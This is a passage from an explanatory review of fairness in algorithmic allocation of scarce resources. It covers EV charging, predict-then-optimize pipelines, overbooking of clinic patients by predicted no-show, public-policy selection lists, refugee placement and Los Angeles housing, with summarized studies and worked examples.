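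Sharma and Meshram compare two classes of driver. Class A makes up 70% of arrivals, and its cars need 2 to 6 hours and have 3 to 12 hours of slack. Class B cars need 6 to 13 hours and have only 1 to 5 hours of slack. They say that the standard index favours class A and link this to its greater slack. Yet their formula gives every car with slack the same index and ranks cars without slack above them.

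Another possible explanation comes from the formula. When chargers are scarce, many cars wait until they have no slack, and then the cars closest to leaving go first. A class A car with three hours left goes before a class B car with ten, and the class B car cannot finish if it misses even one hour. The operator also keeps charging cars that can no longer finish, because each hour still reduces the penalty. With more chargers, fewer cars run out of slack, so the order of service matters less.

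Sharma and Meshram report that the bias shrinks as the number of chargers rises from 20 to 40 in a station with 50 spaces. But by their description, class B cars in that experiment need at least seven hours of charging and stay at most five, so no scheduler could finish charging any of them. In a larger and more informative simulation with 80 spaces, a rule designed to help class B raises that class's completion rate, but the advantage over an index that ignores fairness disappears at 45 chargers. Part of the gap between the classes here comes from prices, since the operator earns 2.2 for an hour of charging a class A car and only 0.9 for a class B car.

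### A share of the chargers or a share of the finished cars

The operator could reserve 30% of the chargers for class B, which makes up 30% of arrivals. Sharma and Meshram call a guaranteed share of service *input fairness*. In the station with 50 spaces, class B cars need 9.5 hours on average and class A cars need 4. With ten chargers, the three reserved for class B could finish about 32 cars in 100 hours, while the other seven could finish 175 class A cars. But 75 class B cars arrive for every 175 class A cars, so a class B car would be less than half as likely to finish. To equalize completion rates, the operator would have to give class B about half the chargers.

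*Outcome fairness* instead guarantees that a minimum share of a class's cars finish. The scheduler tracks how far class B has fallen short of a target, such as half its cars finishing, and adds a bonus that grows with the shortfall to the index of each class B car that can still finish. All cars with slack otherwise have the same index, so even a tiny bonus puts class B's ahead of class A's.

In simulations of 5,000 time slots with 5 to 30 chargers, the station consistently finished charging a larger share of class B's cars under this rule than under the 30% quota. The rule also reduced the operator's profit. In the 80-space station, the reduction was largest with 20 to 25 chargers and disappeared at 50. If the station has too few chargers to meet the target, however, the shortfall keeps growing.

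### When the optimiser equalises predictions

An institution can also give its fairness rule to an *optimiser*, a program that searches for the best allocation within set limits. The optimiser must use predicted benefits because nobody knows the true ones yet. *Fairness Under Prediction Error in Predict-Then-Optimize Pipelines* (Osei, 2026) tests whether groups that receive equal predicted benefits also receive equal true ones. Its fairness rule, a form of demographic parity, requires the same average benefit in each group.

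Suppose an agency has three units of support for two groups of three people, and can give each person any amount up to one unit. Its model predicts how much each person would benefit from a full unit.

| Person | Predicted benefit | Units received |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 10 | 1 |
| A2 | 6 | 0.2 |
| A3 | 2 | 0 |
| B1 | 8 | 1 |
| B2 | 4 | 0.8 |
| B3 | 1 | 0 |

Each group gets a total predicted benefit of 11.2, and if the predictions are right, the true benefits are equal too. If the model wrongly predicts 11 for A1, the optimiser moves a tenth of a unit from A2 to B2 to keep the predicted totals equal. Both predicted totals are now 11.6, so an auditor who checked only the predictions would find no gap, but group A's true benefit is 10.6 and group B's is 11.6.

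Within each group, the optimiser serves people in order of predicted benefit, so at most one person per group receives a fraction of a unit. When a prediction changes slightly, only the shares of these marginal recipients, A2 and B2, change. The example shows that a small error about someone who receives a full unit can cause such a change, because that person's predicted benefit counts towards the totals that the optimiser has to equalise. The same one-point error in A2's prediction would have moved only about a fiftieth of a unit. Osei concludes that small errors matter only if they concern the marginal recipients, but this correctly rules out only errors about people who receive nothing. An auditor therefore has to check the predictions for people who receive a full unit as well as those for the marginal recipients.

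Osei simulated populations in which 30% of people belong to a minority group and the budget covers 30% of the population. The average true benefit is 2.0 in the majority and 1.4 in the minority. The model's predictions are the true benefits plus random noise with the same distribution in both groups, so they are equally accurate for both. With perfect predictions there was no gap. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, as large as the spread of true benefits within each group, the minority received about 0.015 less per head. At a standard deviation of 2 the gap was 0.077, and with still more noise it levelled off at around 0.155.

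Increasing the population from 500 to 8,000 made the results vary less from run to run but left the average gap about the same. The gap persists because noise makes high predictions too high on average, and more so in the group with the lower average benefit. At a noise level of 0.5, a person's expected true benefit lies halfway between the prediction and the group's average. Someone with a predicted benefit of 2.6 therefore has an expected true benefit of 2.3 in the majority group but 2.0 in the minority group.

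Equal errors were not enough in this simulation because the predictions, though equally accurate in both groups, were not calibrated. Calibrating them within each group, using the same information, could have repaired the allocation. The people who received support would then have benefited on average as much as predicted, and in a large population the gap would have nearly vanished.

Osei also ran the test on 2018 census data, using a model that predicted income without seeing race. Income stood in for benefit. In California, the gap between White and Black people was $19,112 per head without a fairness rule. Equalising the predicted benefits left a true gap of $6,577, or 34% of the original. In Texas, 36% remained. Few agencies would give the most support to people with the highest incomes, so these figures may not apply to real programmes. Osei reports the model's overall accuracy, which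 was moderate, but not its errors by race.

### Training a model for fair predictions and fair decisions

The agency could try to solve the problem earlier, by training its model to make predictions that lead to fair decisions. In *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning*, Wang and Chen (2026) train models with up to three goals: accurate predictions, errors of equal size across groups, and fair decisions. Their measure of prediction fairness compares the groups' average squared errors, so it differs from equalised odds.

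For decisions, they use *alpha-fairness*, a family of formulas in which a number, alpha, sets how much weight the worst-off get. At zero, only the total benefit counts. At 2, the setting behind most of their main results, the optimiser minimises the sum of 1 ÷ benefit over all recipients, so a small gain for someone with very little counts for a lot. If one patient benefits four times as much per unit of care as another and care costs the same for both, the optimiser gives the first patient half as many units, which still provide twice the benefit.

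Wang and Chen measure how much of this fairness a decision loses because the predictions are imperfect. One experiment uses records of 48,784 American patients, 11% of them Black, and a budget that covers 30% of the cost of giving everyone a full unit of care. The researchers used chronic conditions and avoidable medical spending to construct each patient's benefit from care. The other experiment shares three resources among 200 invented people in two equal-sized groups with a large built-in imbalance between them. The table gives results for the largest model. The error gaps are on different scales in the two experiments, so they can be compared only within an experiment.

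| Training goals | Patients: fairness lost | Patients: error gap | Invented groups: fairness lost | Invented groups: error gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.139 | 21.2 | 0.216 | 0.311 |
| Fair decisions only | 0.129 | 71.0 | 0.219 | 0.393 |
| Fair decisions and equal errors | 0.129 | 27.2 | 0.218 | 0.132 |
| All three | 0.130 | 25.3 | 0.215 | 0.142 |

Training only for fair decisions more than tripled the error gap among patients. Based on the formula, this may be because the optimiser divides a fixed budget according to how patients compare with one another. Doubling every predicted benefit would leave the allocation unchanged, so training only on the decisions does little to correct the size of the predicted benefits.

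Adding the goal of equal errors removed most of that gap without any observed harm to the decisions. Among patients, adding a goal of accuracy instead worked just as well, so the fairness goal may not have been necessary. The fairness goal helped more in the invented population, and its benefit grew with the imbalance between the groups. Wang and Chen came closest to finding a conflict at a somewhat lower imbalance. When they added equal errors to training that aimed only at accuracy, the fairness lost rose from 0.215 to 0.228, but results varied by more than that between runs.

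Training for fair decisions made the most difference when the model was simple and alpha was high. With a linear model of the patients, the best joint method lost 0.130 in fairness, a third less than the 0.193 lost by training for accuracy alone. Training for fair decisions alone lost 0.229. When alpha was 0.5 or 1.5, the advantage over training for accuracy alone disappeared, and some decision-focused methods did worse.

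The results are limited evidence about fairness between racial groups in the final allocation. Wang and Chen designed their formula to compare groups, but they show that when alpha is 2, it reduces to a formula about individuals that ignores group membership. Two allocations could therefore score equally well even if Black patients received much less in one of them. A race-aware objective, such as the one researchers have tried on clinic appointments, has to compare the groups directly.

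### Equal scores where nobody is near the cut-off

If a company has enough staff to telephone only its 200 highest-scoring customers, the others get no call whether they score 10% or 30%. Forcing two groups' scores to match across the whole range may therefore make the model less accurate without changing who gets a call. *Decision-Centric Fairness* (De Vos, Van Belle and colleagues, 2025) compares that approach with one that equalises scores only where a cut-off might plausibly fall.

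Both approaches aim for demographic parity between men and women. Training penalizes prediction errors and differences between the two groups' scores. The penalty for group differences covers either all scores or only the top scores in each group. De Vos and colleagues chose how many top scores to include by counting how many people an unconstrained model placed above the lowest cut-off the institution might use.

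The researchers tested the two approaches on two customer-retention datasets, including telecoms records, and on a standard census dataset. Each dataset covered between 7,032 and 44,942 people. In one of the customer datasets, they also added bias by changing the recorded outcomes of 25%, 50% or 75% of one group's negative cases to positive, starting with those that looked most like positives.

Equalising only the top scores consistently gave a better combination of accuracy and parity above the cut-off. With 25% of the outcomes changed, the two approaches performed about equally well, but the advantage grew with more bias and a higher cut-off. The advantage was also larger on one of the two parity measures. De Vos and colleagues acknowledge that this may be partly because that measure closely matches the penalty used in training.

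The narrower approach works only if the institution knows roughly where its cut-off will be. If the company hires more staff and starts telephoning its top 1,000 customers, it will use scores that the training did not equalise. The company would have to choose a range wide enough to cover any capacity it expects to have.

### How often capacity sets the cut-off

In *Operationalizing Fairness*, Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026) test how often an institution's fairness settings affect its cut-off. They calculate a weighted sum of the share of true cases missed, the share of non-cases flagged and the gap between groups' true positive rates. The institution picks the single cut-off with the lowest sum. If that would flag more people than it can serve, it raises the cut-off until the number fits.

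Suppose an office has 250 places for 1,000 people. If it would flag 400 of them under its current weights, the limit on places sets the cut-off at the 250th-highest score. Increasing the weight on fairness then changes nothing unless it reduces the number the office would flag to below 250.

The researchers ran three types of model on census income data, the COMPAS records and medical data on diabetes. They compared women with men, African American defendants with others, and patients aged 80 or over with younger ones. None of the models had to meet a fairness criterion, because the fairness weight applied only to the choice of cut-off.

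| Capacity, as a share of all people | Settings in which capacity fixed the cut-off | True cases flagged, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98.7% | 25.5% |
| 25% | 80.8% | 42.5% |
| 40% | 42.1% | 68.2% |

The 80.8% figure comes from 9,000 settings and depends heavily on the weights. At the same capacity level, capacity fixed the cut-off in only 32.2% of settings when missed cases had a weight of 0.5, and in all settings when they had a weight of 3. An institution that cares a lot about missed cases will want to flag more people than it can serve, so the result partly reflects the chosen weights. It does not measure how often real agencies run out of places.

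The office can narrow the gap only by raising the cut-off and leaving places empty, because the design uses one cut-off for everyone. The researchers chose a single cut-off because American law restricts separate ones in hiring and lending. In the COMPAS data, increasing the fairness weight from 0.5 to 3 reduced the gap in true positive rates from 19.5 to 16.4 percentage points, but it also reduced the share of true cases flagged from 32.5% to 26.2%.

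Singh and colleagues also report that, with equalised odds imposed at 25% capacity, the allocation reached true cases about as rarely as a lottery would. This may be due to the method they used to impose equalised odds. In Gölz and colleagues' credit data, the best allocation under equalised odds lost far less efficiency, although it could treat each group's scores differently.

### Checking equality in the longest waits

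A manager who has chosen a fairness rule still has to find out whether a schedule meets it. *The Implementation Cost of Fairness in Service Policy Selection* studies how much data this takes, using a simulated emergency department that runs for 12 hours a day. The department has two triage nurses, three main clinicians, two clinicians on a fast track for less urgent cases, and one staff member who helps patients communicate. Half the patients belong to a group in which 90% need that help. They take longer to triage and treat, and patients in either group may leave if they wait too long.

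The researchers compare 12 scheduling policies, including first come, first served, priority for urgent patients, and fast-track rules that adjust priorities to narrow the gap between groups. None uses a classifier. The best policy is the one that meets the most waiting-time targets, after deductions for patients who leave and for complexity, while keeping the gap between groups within a limit. There are three versions of the limit:

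- The groups' average waits may differ by at most 13 minutes.
- Their 90th percentiles, the waits that only a tenth of patients exceed, may differ by at most 28 minutes.
- The average waits of the worst-served tenth of each group may differ by at most 38 minutes.

The researchers set these limits so that all three measures would select the same best policy given unlimited data. Each sample is a simulated day's results for one group under one policy. With 5,000 samples, a manager could identify the best policy at least 85% of the time using average waits, but not using either of the other measures. For the worst-served tenth, the best sampling method succeeded about 80% of the time, even though it concentrated on the policies that were hardest to tell apart.

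Long waits are harder to compare because few patients have them. If both groups' waits follow a distribution of the same shape, with one group's shifted by a constant amount, checking the 90th percentile takes

0.9 × 0.1 ÷ (*v* × *f*²)

times as many samples as checking the average. Here *v* is the variance of the waits, and *f* is the probability density at the 90th percentile, which is low when few patients wait about that long. The ratio is about 2.9 for a bell-shaped distribution and 9 for an exponential one. In a separate simulation with many extreme waits, checking the worst-served tenth took more than three times as many samples as checking the averages.

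The number of samples needed also grows with the inverse square of the distance between the limit and the gap that determines which policy is best. If that gap is 34 minutes, tightening the limit from 38 minutes to 36 halves the distance, which requires about four times as many samples.

A hospital can simulate thousands of days on a computer, but it then learns only about simulated patients. Testing the policies on real patients would take much longer. Even if every day supplied one sample for each group, collecting 5,000 samples would take 2,500 days, or almost seven years.

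## Real records replayed through an allocation rule

Researchers can test a scheduling rule much faster on a clinic's old records than on new patients. In this kind of replay, or *backtest*, a computer reschedules last year's patients under the new rule, and researchers use the record of who showed up to calculate how long each group would have waited.

The records cannot show how people would have reacted to the new schedule, so a replay usually assumes that a patient who kept a nine o'clock appointment would also have kept one at half past ten, and that a long wait would not have put her off the next visit. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2026) add in *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* that replays cannot fully account for staff who ignore a recommendation, people who gain only by displacing others, or conditions that change after a model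 is trained.

How much this matters depends on what the records contain. An agency can look up whether a list of 500 names would have included the people who later went to jail, but it has to estimate whether a refugee sent to one city would have found work in another. Errors in that estimate may make the new rule look better than it is.

### Who gets the overbooked slots

Clinics have a practical reason to double-book the patients who seem least likely to come. *Adaptive Double-Booking Strategy for Outpatient Scheduling Using Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews simulations in which overbooking based on predicted no-shows worked better than overbooking at random or by a fixed percentage.

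*Overbooked and Overlooked* (Samorani, Harris and colleagues, 2019) examined which patients end up in the crowded slots. It used about 40,000 appointments from a large outpatient clinic on the American East Coast, according to Jercich's *Study: Scheduling systems lead to longer wait times for Black patients*. Black patients at the clinic were more likely than others to miss an appointment. When the researchers applied state-of-the-art scheduling methods, which minimise a weighted sum of patients' waiting time and the doctor's idle time and overtime, Black patients waited about 30% longer than non-Black patients.

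*Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI* (Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues, 2022) explains the mechanism with a session of four half-hour slots and five patients. Patients *a* and *b* are non-Black, and *c*, *d* and *e* are Black. The attendance chances below are invented. When *d* and *e* both come, each is equally likely to go first.

| Patient | Slot | Chance of coming | When the patient has to wait 30 minutes | Average wait for a patient who comes |
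|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 9:00 | 90% | Never | 0 minutes |
| *d*, *e* | 9:30 | 50% each | The other one comes and goes first (25%) | 7.5 minutes |
| *c* | 10:00 | 50% | *d* and *e* both come (25%) | 7.5 minutes |
| *b* | 10:30 | 90% | *c*, *d* and *e* all come (12.5%) | 3.75 minutes |

The Black patients who show up wait 7.5 minutes on average and the other patients wait 1.9, although every prediction is exactly right. Patient *c* has a slot alone but has to wait whenever the double-booked slot runs over. The scheduler puts *c* there because *c* stays away half the time, which lets the doctor catch up before *b* arrives.

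Two other ways of filling the same slots show what the clinic gains from this order.

| Arrangement | Average wait, *a* and *b* | Average wait, *c*, *d* and *e* | Total waiting per session | Doctor's overtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.9 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 14.6 minutes | 3.4 minutes |
| *a* and *c* swapped | 7.1 minutes | 5.0 minutes | 20.3 minutes | 6.1 minutes |
| Names drawn at random | 6.9 minutes | 9.0 minutes | 25.8 minutes | 5.0 minutes |

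Swapping *a* and *c* reverses the gap, but reliable patients now follow the double-booked slot, so a delay there usually lasts until the end of the session. Drawing names at random can put two reliable patients in the same slot, so it narrows the gap by making everyone worse off on average, including the Black patients.

### Four ways to close the gap

Shanklin and colleagues compare four remedies that Samorani and colleagues tried, including two that change the predictions and two that change the scheduler's objective. The efficiency loss is the increase in the weighted total of waiting, idle time and overtime over a scheduler that ignores fairness.

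| Remedy | Extra waiting for Black patients | Efficiency loss |
|---|---|---|
| No predictive model | 0% | 14% |
| Model without socio-economic features | 10% | 4% |
| Race-aware objective | Not significant | 1% |
| Race-unaware objective | 8% | 4% |

Without a model, the scheduler treats all patients as equally likely to come. This removes the reason for putting Black patients in the worst slots, but it also leaves no way to identify which patients are safe to double-book.

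In the second remedy, the model still uses details such as the day of the week and the patient's past missed visits, but not postcode, marital status or employment. A gap of 10% remains because a patient's attendance history also correlates with race. If someone has missed visits because the bus is unreliable, the model can give her a high score without using her postcode.

The race-aware objective keeps the full model but minimises the waiting time of the racial group with the longest expected wait, rather than everyone's. On waits alone, the swapped arrangement above scores slightly better under this objective, because the worse-off group waits 7.1 minutes instead of 7.5. The swap makes the overall schedule much worse in that example, but a session with five patients offers few possible arrangements. In Samorani and colleagues' experiments, removing the significant gap made the schedule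 only 1% worse.

The race-unaware objective minimises the waits of the individual patients expected to wait longest, whatever their race. Samorani and colleagues concluded that their race-unaware methods failed to achieve both efficiency and fairness, but Shanklin and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, say this one "largely avoids" the trade-off. The objective removes about three-quarters of the original 30% gap, but leaving out a few features removes two-thirds of it for the same loss of efficiency.

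These are percentage gaps, so they do not show whether Black patients would spend less time in the waiting room. Random placement in the five-patient session narrows the gap but lengthens Black patients' average wait. A clinic choosing a remedy would need each group's waits in minutes.

### Whether a scheduler may use race

The remedy that worked best uses race directly. Shanklin and colleagues note that American law regulates such use in housing, lending and hiring, but had not done so in healthcare. The FDA's 2019 guidelines suggested keeping race out of critical tasks such as diagnosis. Shanklin and colleagues think booking appointments may not count as critical, which would make a ban on race-aware scheduling less likely.

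In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule against discrimination through tools that support patient care decisions. The rule does not cover patient scheduling, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*. Fierce Healthcare reported that the department was asking whether to extend it to scheduling algorithms, which some commenters had said could discriminate.

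Leaving race out of a model does not remove the legal risk, because the model can still use a postcode or an attendance record as a stand-in. Shanklin and colleagues point out that American law has treated such *proxy discrimination* as a form of intentional discrimination, even though a developer may cause it by accident.

The main ethical objection to a race-aware scheduler is that it brings race back into a decision that many people hoped a computer would make without it. Shanklin and colleagues reply that a "colourblind" scheduler is not neutral, because it turns existing disadvantages into longer waits and so helps to preserve them. In Jercich's article, Shannon Harris, a researcher on the overbooking study, gives the example of Black patients who miss appointments because of transport problems, then get overbooked slots and wait longer. The study starts from the view that punishing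 Black patients for a lower predicted attendance rate is unethical.

That answers the complaint that the scheduler should ignore race better than it answers a particular patient's objection. A White patient who relies on the same unreliable bus has the same reason to object to a crowded slot, but the race-aware objective helps her only if her group is the one expected to wait longest. The race-unaware objective would protect her but leave more of the racial gap in place. The clinic could also provide transport, which would help both patients and make the predictions less unequal.

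### What equal error rates would have changed

The overbooking study does not show that a model with equal error rates produced an unfair schedule. Shanklin and colleagues describe the predictions as technically accurate given the data, but nobody has shown that the model's true and false positive rates were the same for Black and non-Black patients. If the model's scores were calibrated, they could not also have met equalised odds, because the two groups missed appointments at different rates and the predictions were imperfect.

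The 200 invented patients from the first clinic show what might happen if a model did meet equalised odds. The model flags 42 people in group A, of whom 12 will attend, and 31 in group B, of whom 16 will attend. In each group, it flags one in five of the patients who will attend. The schedule has 36 bad places, each either in an overbooked slot or just after one.

The clinic could fill the bad places by lottery among the flagged patients. As with the 310 places, this keeps the groups equal. In each group, about 10% of the patients who attend get a bad place.

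To minimise cost, a scheduler will start with the highest scores instead. The 36 highest-scoring patients might include 32 from group A and four from group B, with a quarter of those from each group attending.

| How the clinic fills 36 bad places | Attending patients in a bad place, group A | Attending patients in a bad place, group B |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery among flagged patients | 6 of 60 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
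| Highest scores first | 8 of 60 (13%) | 1 of 80 (1%) |

The flags still meet equalised odds, but attending patients in group A are now about ten times as likely to get a bad place. The gap returns because the developers equalised errors at a single threshold, while the scheduler uses the differences between scores above it. The gap would not return if attending patients had the same distribution of scores in both groups, which means equal false positive rates at every threshold. Even then, waits could differ between the groups if one group more often shared slots with patients who turn up.

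A real no-show model may fail in other ways. In *External Validation of an EHR-Based Model for Risk of Patient No-Show*, Agovi, Serdarevic and colleagues (2025) tested a model that the health records company Epic makes and more than 142 healthcare organisations use. They compared its predictions with the actual attendance of 92,457 patients at 12 community clinics in north Texas, where patients missed 23% of appointments.

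The model was poor at distinguishing patients who missed appointments from those who did not. Given one of each, it gave the higher score to the patient who missed the appointment only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This figure was about the same for Hispanic, Black and White patients, and 53% for patients from other groups. The scores were also too extreme. When the model put one patient's odds of missing a visit at four times another's, the real odds were typically only about 1.8 times as high.

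| Group | Missed appointments predicted for every 100 that occurred |
|---|---|
| Hispanic | 101 |
| Black | 86 |
| White | 105 |
| Other groups | 127 |

The model was therefore not calibrated by race. It underestimated Black patients' risk of missing appointments, which the overbooking study might not lead one to expect. If a clinic used these scores to decide whom to double-book, the error would spare some Black patients a crowded slot. If it used them to decide whom to telephone with a reminder, some Black patients would miss calls that might have helped them. Agovi and colleagues warn of such missed outreach for some racial and ethnic groups. They did not report true or false positive rates for each group, so their results do not show whether the model came close to equalised odds at any threshold.

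The schedule in the overbooking study is still only a calculation from past attendance, although a hospital has met the same problem in practice.

### Choosing 500 names from a list

A replay needs fewer assumptions when an agency only has to choose whom to help and the records show who turned out to need it. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied four such choices:

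- Johnson County in Kansas had the staff to offer mental health support to 500 people at risk of returning to jail.
- San Jose in California could not inspect all of its 4,500 multi-unit properties every year.
- El Salvador's education ministry had too little money to support every student at risk of dropping out, so the researchers selected 10,000 of about 300,000 in one state.
- The crowdfunding site DonorsChoose hosts teachers' requests for classroom supplies, and the researchers imagined a programme that could help 1,000 struggling requests.

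Their fairness criterion was equal opportunity on the final list. For example, the 500 names in Kansas should include the same share of each racial group's true cases. Before any correction, this share was about 50% higher for White people than for others. In El Salvador, the disparity between students unusually old for their grade and other students reached 250%.

The researchers removed the disparities by giving each group its own threshold. For each person, they calculated the share of the group's true cases that the agency would reach by working down the group's list to that person. They then ranked everyone together by that share, starting with the lowest, and filled the places in that order. They set the thresholds on records from one period and tested them on the next, because an agency has to choose its list before it knows the outcomes.

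The correction worked well on the later records. In Kansas, the share of true cases reached had been 40% to 100% higher for White people than for Black people, depending on the period. The correction made the two shares almost equal. In all four settings, the proportion of places that went to true cases changed by less than one percentage point, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

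An invented example shows how such a large gap can close with little loss in the total number of true cases reached. Group A has 500 true cases and group B has 250. An agency lists the 500 people with the highest scores, including 400 from group A, of whom 240 are true cases, and 100 from group B, of whom 60 are. The agency therefore reaches 48% of the true cases in group A and 24% in group B. The lowest-scoring people listed from group A have a 50% chance of being true cases, while the next people in line from group B have a 48% chance. If the agency moves 82 places from group A to group B, it reaches about 40% of the true cases in each group, and the total falls only from 300 to about 298.

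The loss stays small because people on either side of the cut-off have similar chances of being true cases. It would be much larger if the next people in group B had only a 10% chance, as in Bachmat and Livni Navon's extreme example. Rodolfa and colleagues agree that the loss could grow if a model worked much worse for one group.

They also suspect it would rise with more places, since the agency would have to go further down the list to find each extra case. Goethals and colleagues found the reverse in four of their six datasets, where fairness caused the greatest loss when places were scarce. In Kansas, Rodolfa and colleagues found no noticeable loss at any list length they tried, so neither pattern seems general.

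Small groups made the results less stable. Hispanic people made up about 11% of the Kansas records, and the gap between them and White people varied much more from one period to the next. It varied most when the researchers picked the best model separately for each group, probably because a model can look good on a small group by luck.

These replays are good evidence that fairness can carry over from a model to an allocation when the agency measures it on the final list, at the number of places it has. They cover only who gets selected, so they do not show whether an offer of mental health support kept anyone out of jail. The method also requires the agency to use group membership. In the invented example, 82 people from group A lose their places to people with slightly lower scores.

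### Refugees and the places they are sent

Many countries assign newly arrived refugees to a city or region, and the location affects whether they find work. An algorithm can predict each refugee's chance of employment in every location, then fill the available places so that as many refugees as possible are likely to find work. Case workers make the final decision.

Freund, Lykouris and colleagues (2023), in *Group fairness in dynamic refugee assignment*, show that assigning refugees by algorithm can be unfair to a group even if the algorithm knows every refugee's exact chances of finding work. They assume perfect predictions, so the study does not test equal error rates. In their example, two groups of 50 refugees share two cities with 50 places each. Members of group A have a 90% chance of finding work in the first city and 70% in the second, while the chances for group B are 20% and 10%.

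| Who goes to the first city | Group A employed | Group B employed | Total employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of group A | 90% | 10% | 50 |
| Half of each group | 80% | 15% | 47.5 |
| All of group B | 70% | 20% | 45 |

An algorithm that maximises employment chooses the first row, because the better city adds 20 percentage points for a member of group A and only 10 for a member of group B. Everyone in group B then goes to the city that is worse for them.

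Freund and colleagues let an agency set a minimum average employment rate for each group. One version guarantees each group the rate it would get if the agency assigned places at random, which is 15% for group B. Another guarantees the rate each group could reach by making the best use of a proportional share of the places in every city. This is also 15% here, because the members of each group are all alike. A max-min rule sends all of group B to the first city, because group B is worse off however the agency assigns the places.

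Refugees arrive throughout the year, and the agency has to place each one before it knows who will come next. The algorithm therefore assigns each city a deduction, which reflects how useful a place there might be to someone who arrives later. It sends each refugee to the city where the predicted chance of work, minus the deduction, is highest. If the deduction is 15 points larger for the first city than for the second, only members of group A go to the first. To help group B, the algorithm can count its members' chances of work double. For members of group B, the first city then also appears to add 20 points, so they qualify too.

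This adjustment is less reliable for very small groups, since one bad placement can determine the whole group's result. A second algorithm reserves some places so it can send members of struggling groups to the best city for them.

The researchers tested both algorithms on records from 2016. The American data contained 1,175 cases from 26 countries of origin, with groups of one to 331 cases. The Dutch data contained 1,543 cases, grouped by age or education. In several tests, an algorithm that only maximised employment left the worst-off group with less than half its minimum. The first fair algorithm brought this group to at least 91% of the minimum on average in the Dutch data, and the second brought it to at least 92% in the American data. Both fair algorithms achieved 95% to 99% of the highest possible employment, compared with 98% or 99% for a similar algorithm with no fairness rule.

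### When a model marks its own work

These employment figures are predictions. Nobody knows whether a refugee sent to one city would have found work in another, so Freund and colleagues scored the assignments with the model's own estimates. *Matchings, Predictions and Counterfactual Harm in Refugee Resettlement Processes* (2024) notes that earlier matching methods also relied on such estimates and implicitly assumed they were calibrated for each location.

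*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that evaluating an allocation with the same model that chose it can produce large gains that aren't real. Suppose every refugee has a 30% chance of finding work in any of ten cities, so placement makes no difference, and the model's estimates are ten percentage points too high or too low, equally often. Almost every refugee will then have at least one city where the estimate is 40%. If there is room, the algorithm sends them there, and a researcher who scores the result with the same model will report that employment has risen by a third. This error is called the *winner's curse*, and it arises because the algorithm picks the predictions that are too high.

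Bastani and colleagues built a realistic set of simulated refugees for whom no assignment could do better than a random one. The usual replay method still estimated gains of about 60%, within the range of 22% to 75% reported in published studies of real refugee data. Training a second model on separate records to score the results does not reliably solve the problem, because both models may make the same kind of mistake. When a type of refugee is rare in the records, for example, both may pull their estimates towards the average.

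A safer method counts only the cases in which officials sent a refugee where the algorithm would have, and gives more weight to matches that were less likely. It works if officials assigned places at random with known probabilities, but it uses very little of the data. With 27 locations of equal size, only about 44 of the 1,175 American cases would match, which is far too few to compare 26 countries of origin.

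In the Swiss trial that Bansak and colleagues report, algorithmic recommendations raised the share of months refugees spent in work by 2.2 percentage points, or about 10%. This was well below the gains projected in the replays, although the trial used fewer predictors than usual and began just before the pandemic.

The winner's curse also makes it uncertain how much fairness reduces efficiency in Freund and colleagues' study. All their algorithms look better when the model that guided them also scores them, so part of the error may cancel out when one compares a fair assignment with an efficient one. But it will not cancel out if the model overestimates more for some groups than for others. A group could then reach its minimum in the model's predictions but miss it in reality, much as Osei's simulated minority received equal predicted benefits but smaller true ones.

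### Housing in Los Angeles

In *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, Tang, Koçyiğit and colleagues (2023) used the records of 63,764 people whom Los Angeles County had assessed between 2015 and 2019. They designed their rules for allocating housing on the first three years of records and tested them on the last two. They used existing records instead of assigning housing at random to see who benefits, arguing that random assignment may be unethical when it means refusing housing to people in danger, and that the results could take years.

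Their rule resembles the one for refugees. It estimates how likely each person is to stay out of homelessness with a short-term rent subsidy, with each of two kinds of permanent supportive housing, and with none of these. It then subtracts a penalty from the estimate for each scarce option and puts the person in the queue for the option with the highest remaining value. One fairness constraint required that Black, Hispanic and other non-White groups receive housing at least as often as White people, and another required that they fare at least as well afterwards.

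| Allocation rule | People with no recorded return to homelessness within two years |
|---|---|
| No housing or subsidy for anyone | 54.25% |
| The county's actual decisions | 59.46% |
| New rule, no fairness requirement | 62.53% |
| New rule, fair allocation | 62.51% |
| New rule, fair outcomes | 62.53% |

The new rule would have helped about 500 more people a year stay out of homelessness, and adding a fairness requirement would have reduced that number very little. Without one, the rule gave permanent housing to Black people slightly less often than to White people. A fairness requirement on allocation corrected this.

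The requirement for fair outcomes did not worsen overall results, in part because the county's actual decisions already met it. This is compatible with the county committee's finding that Black people returned to homelessness more often, because the committee was describing people who had received permanent supportive housing, while Tang and colleagues compared everyone in each racial group. The study's requirements also let non-White groups do better than White people but not worse, which is easier to achieve than exact equality. This helps explain how one version of the rule could satisfy both requirements at once, although Jo and colleagues had proved that equal allocation and equal outcomes are usually incompatible.

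In the replayed records, the most vulnerable people also tended to benefit most from housing, so the rule based on benefit gave them priority. This eases the worry that such a rule would pass over them.

Like the refugee studies, this one relies on a model to estimate what would have happened to people under different decisions. Tang and colleagues fitted the scoring models to all the records, including years they had not used to develop the rule, and chose the best-calibrated models. Calibration was similar across racial groups, except for a small "Other" group with too few people for reliable estimates. The researchers did not test whether true and false positive rates were equal across groups. The calibration checks make a large racial bias in the estimates less likely, but Bastani and colleagues show that a replay can exaggerate the benefits of a rule even when its model is calibrated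 and the researchers use separate data to score it.

The outcome is also uncertain, because the county does not directly record whether someone becomes homeless again. Tang and colleagues counted a return when a person later appeared in the records of an emergency shelter, a safe haven or a street outreach team. Someone who slept in a car and never met an outreach worker would count as a success. If people in one group were more likely to avoid shelters, that group would appear to do better than it did.

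## Observation of systems in use

When a model is in use, researchers can see whom it selects and how staff respond to it. Several of the models below were biased, so they are not evidence that a fair model leads to unfair schedules. But these cases help locate the source of a gap, which may be the model, the outcome it predicts, the allocation rule or feedback.

### Reminders instead of overbooking

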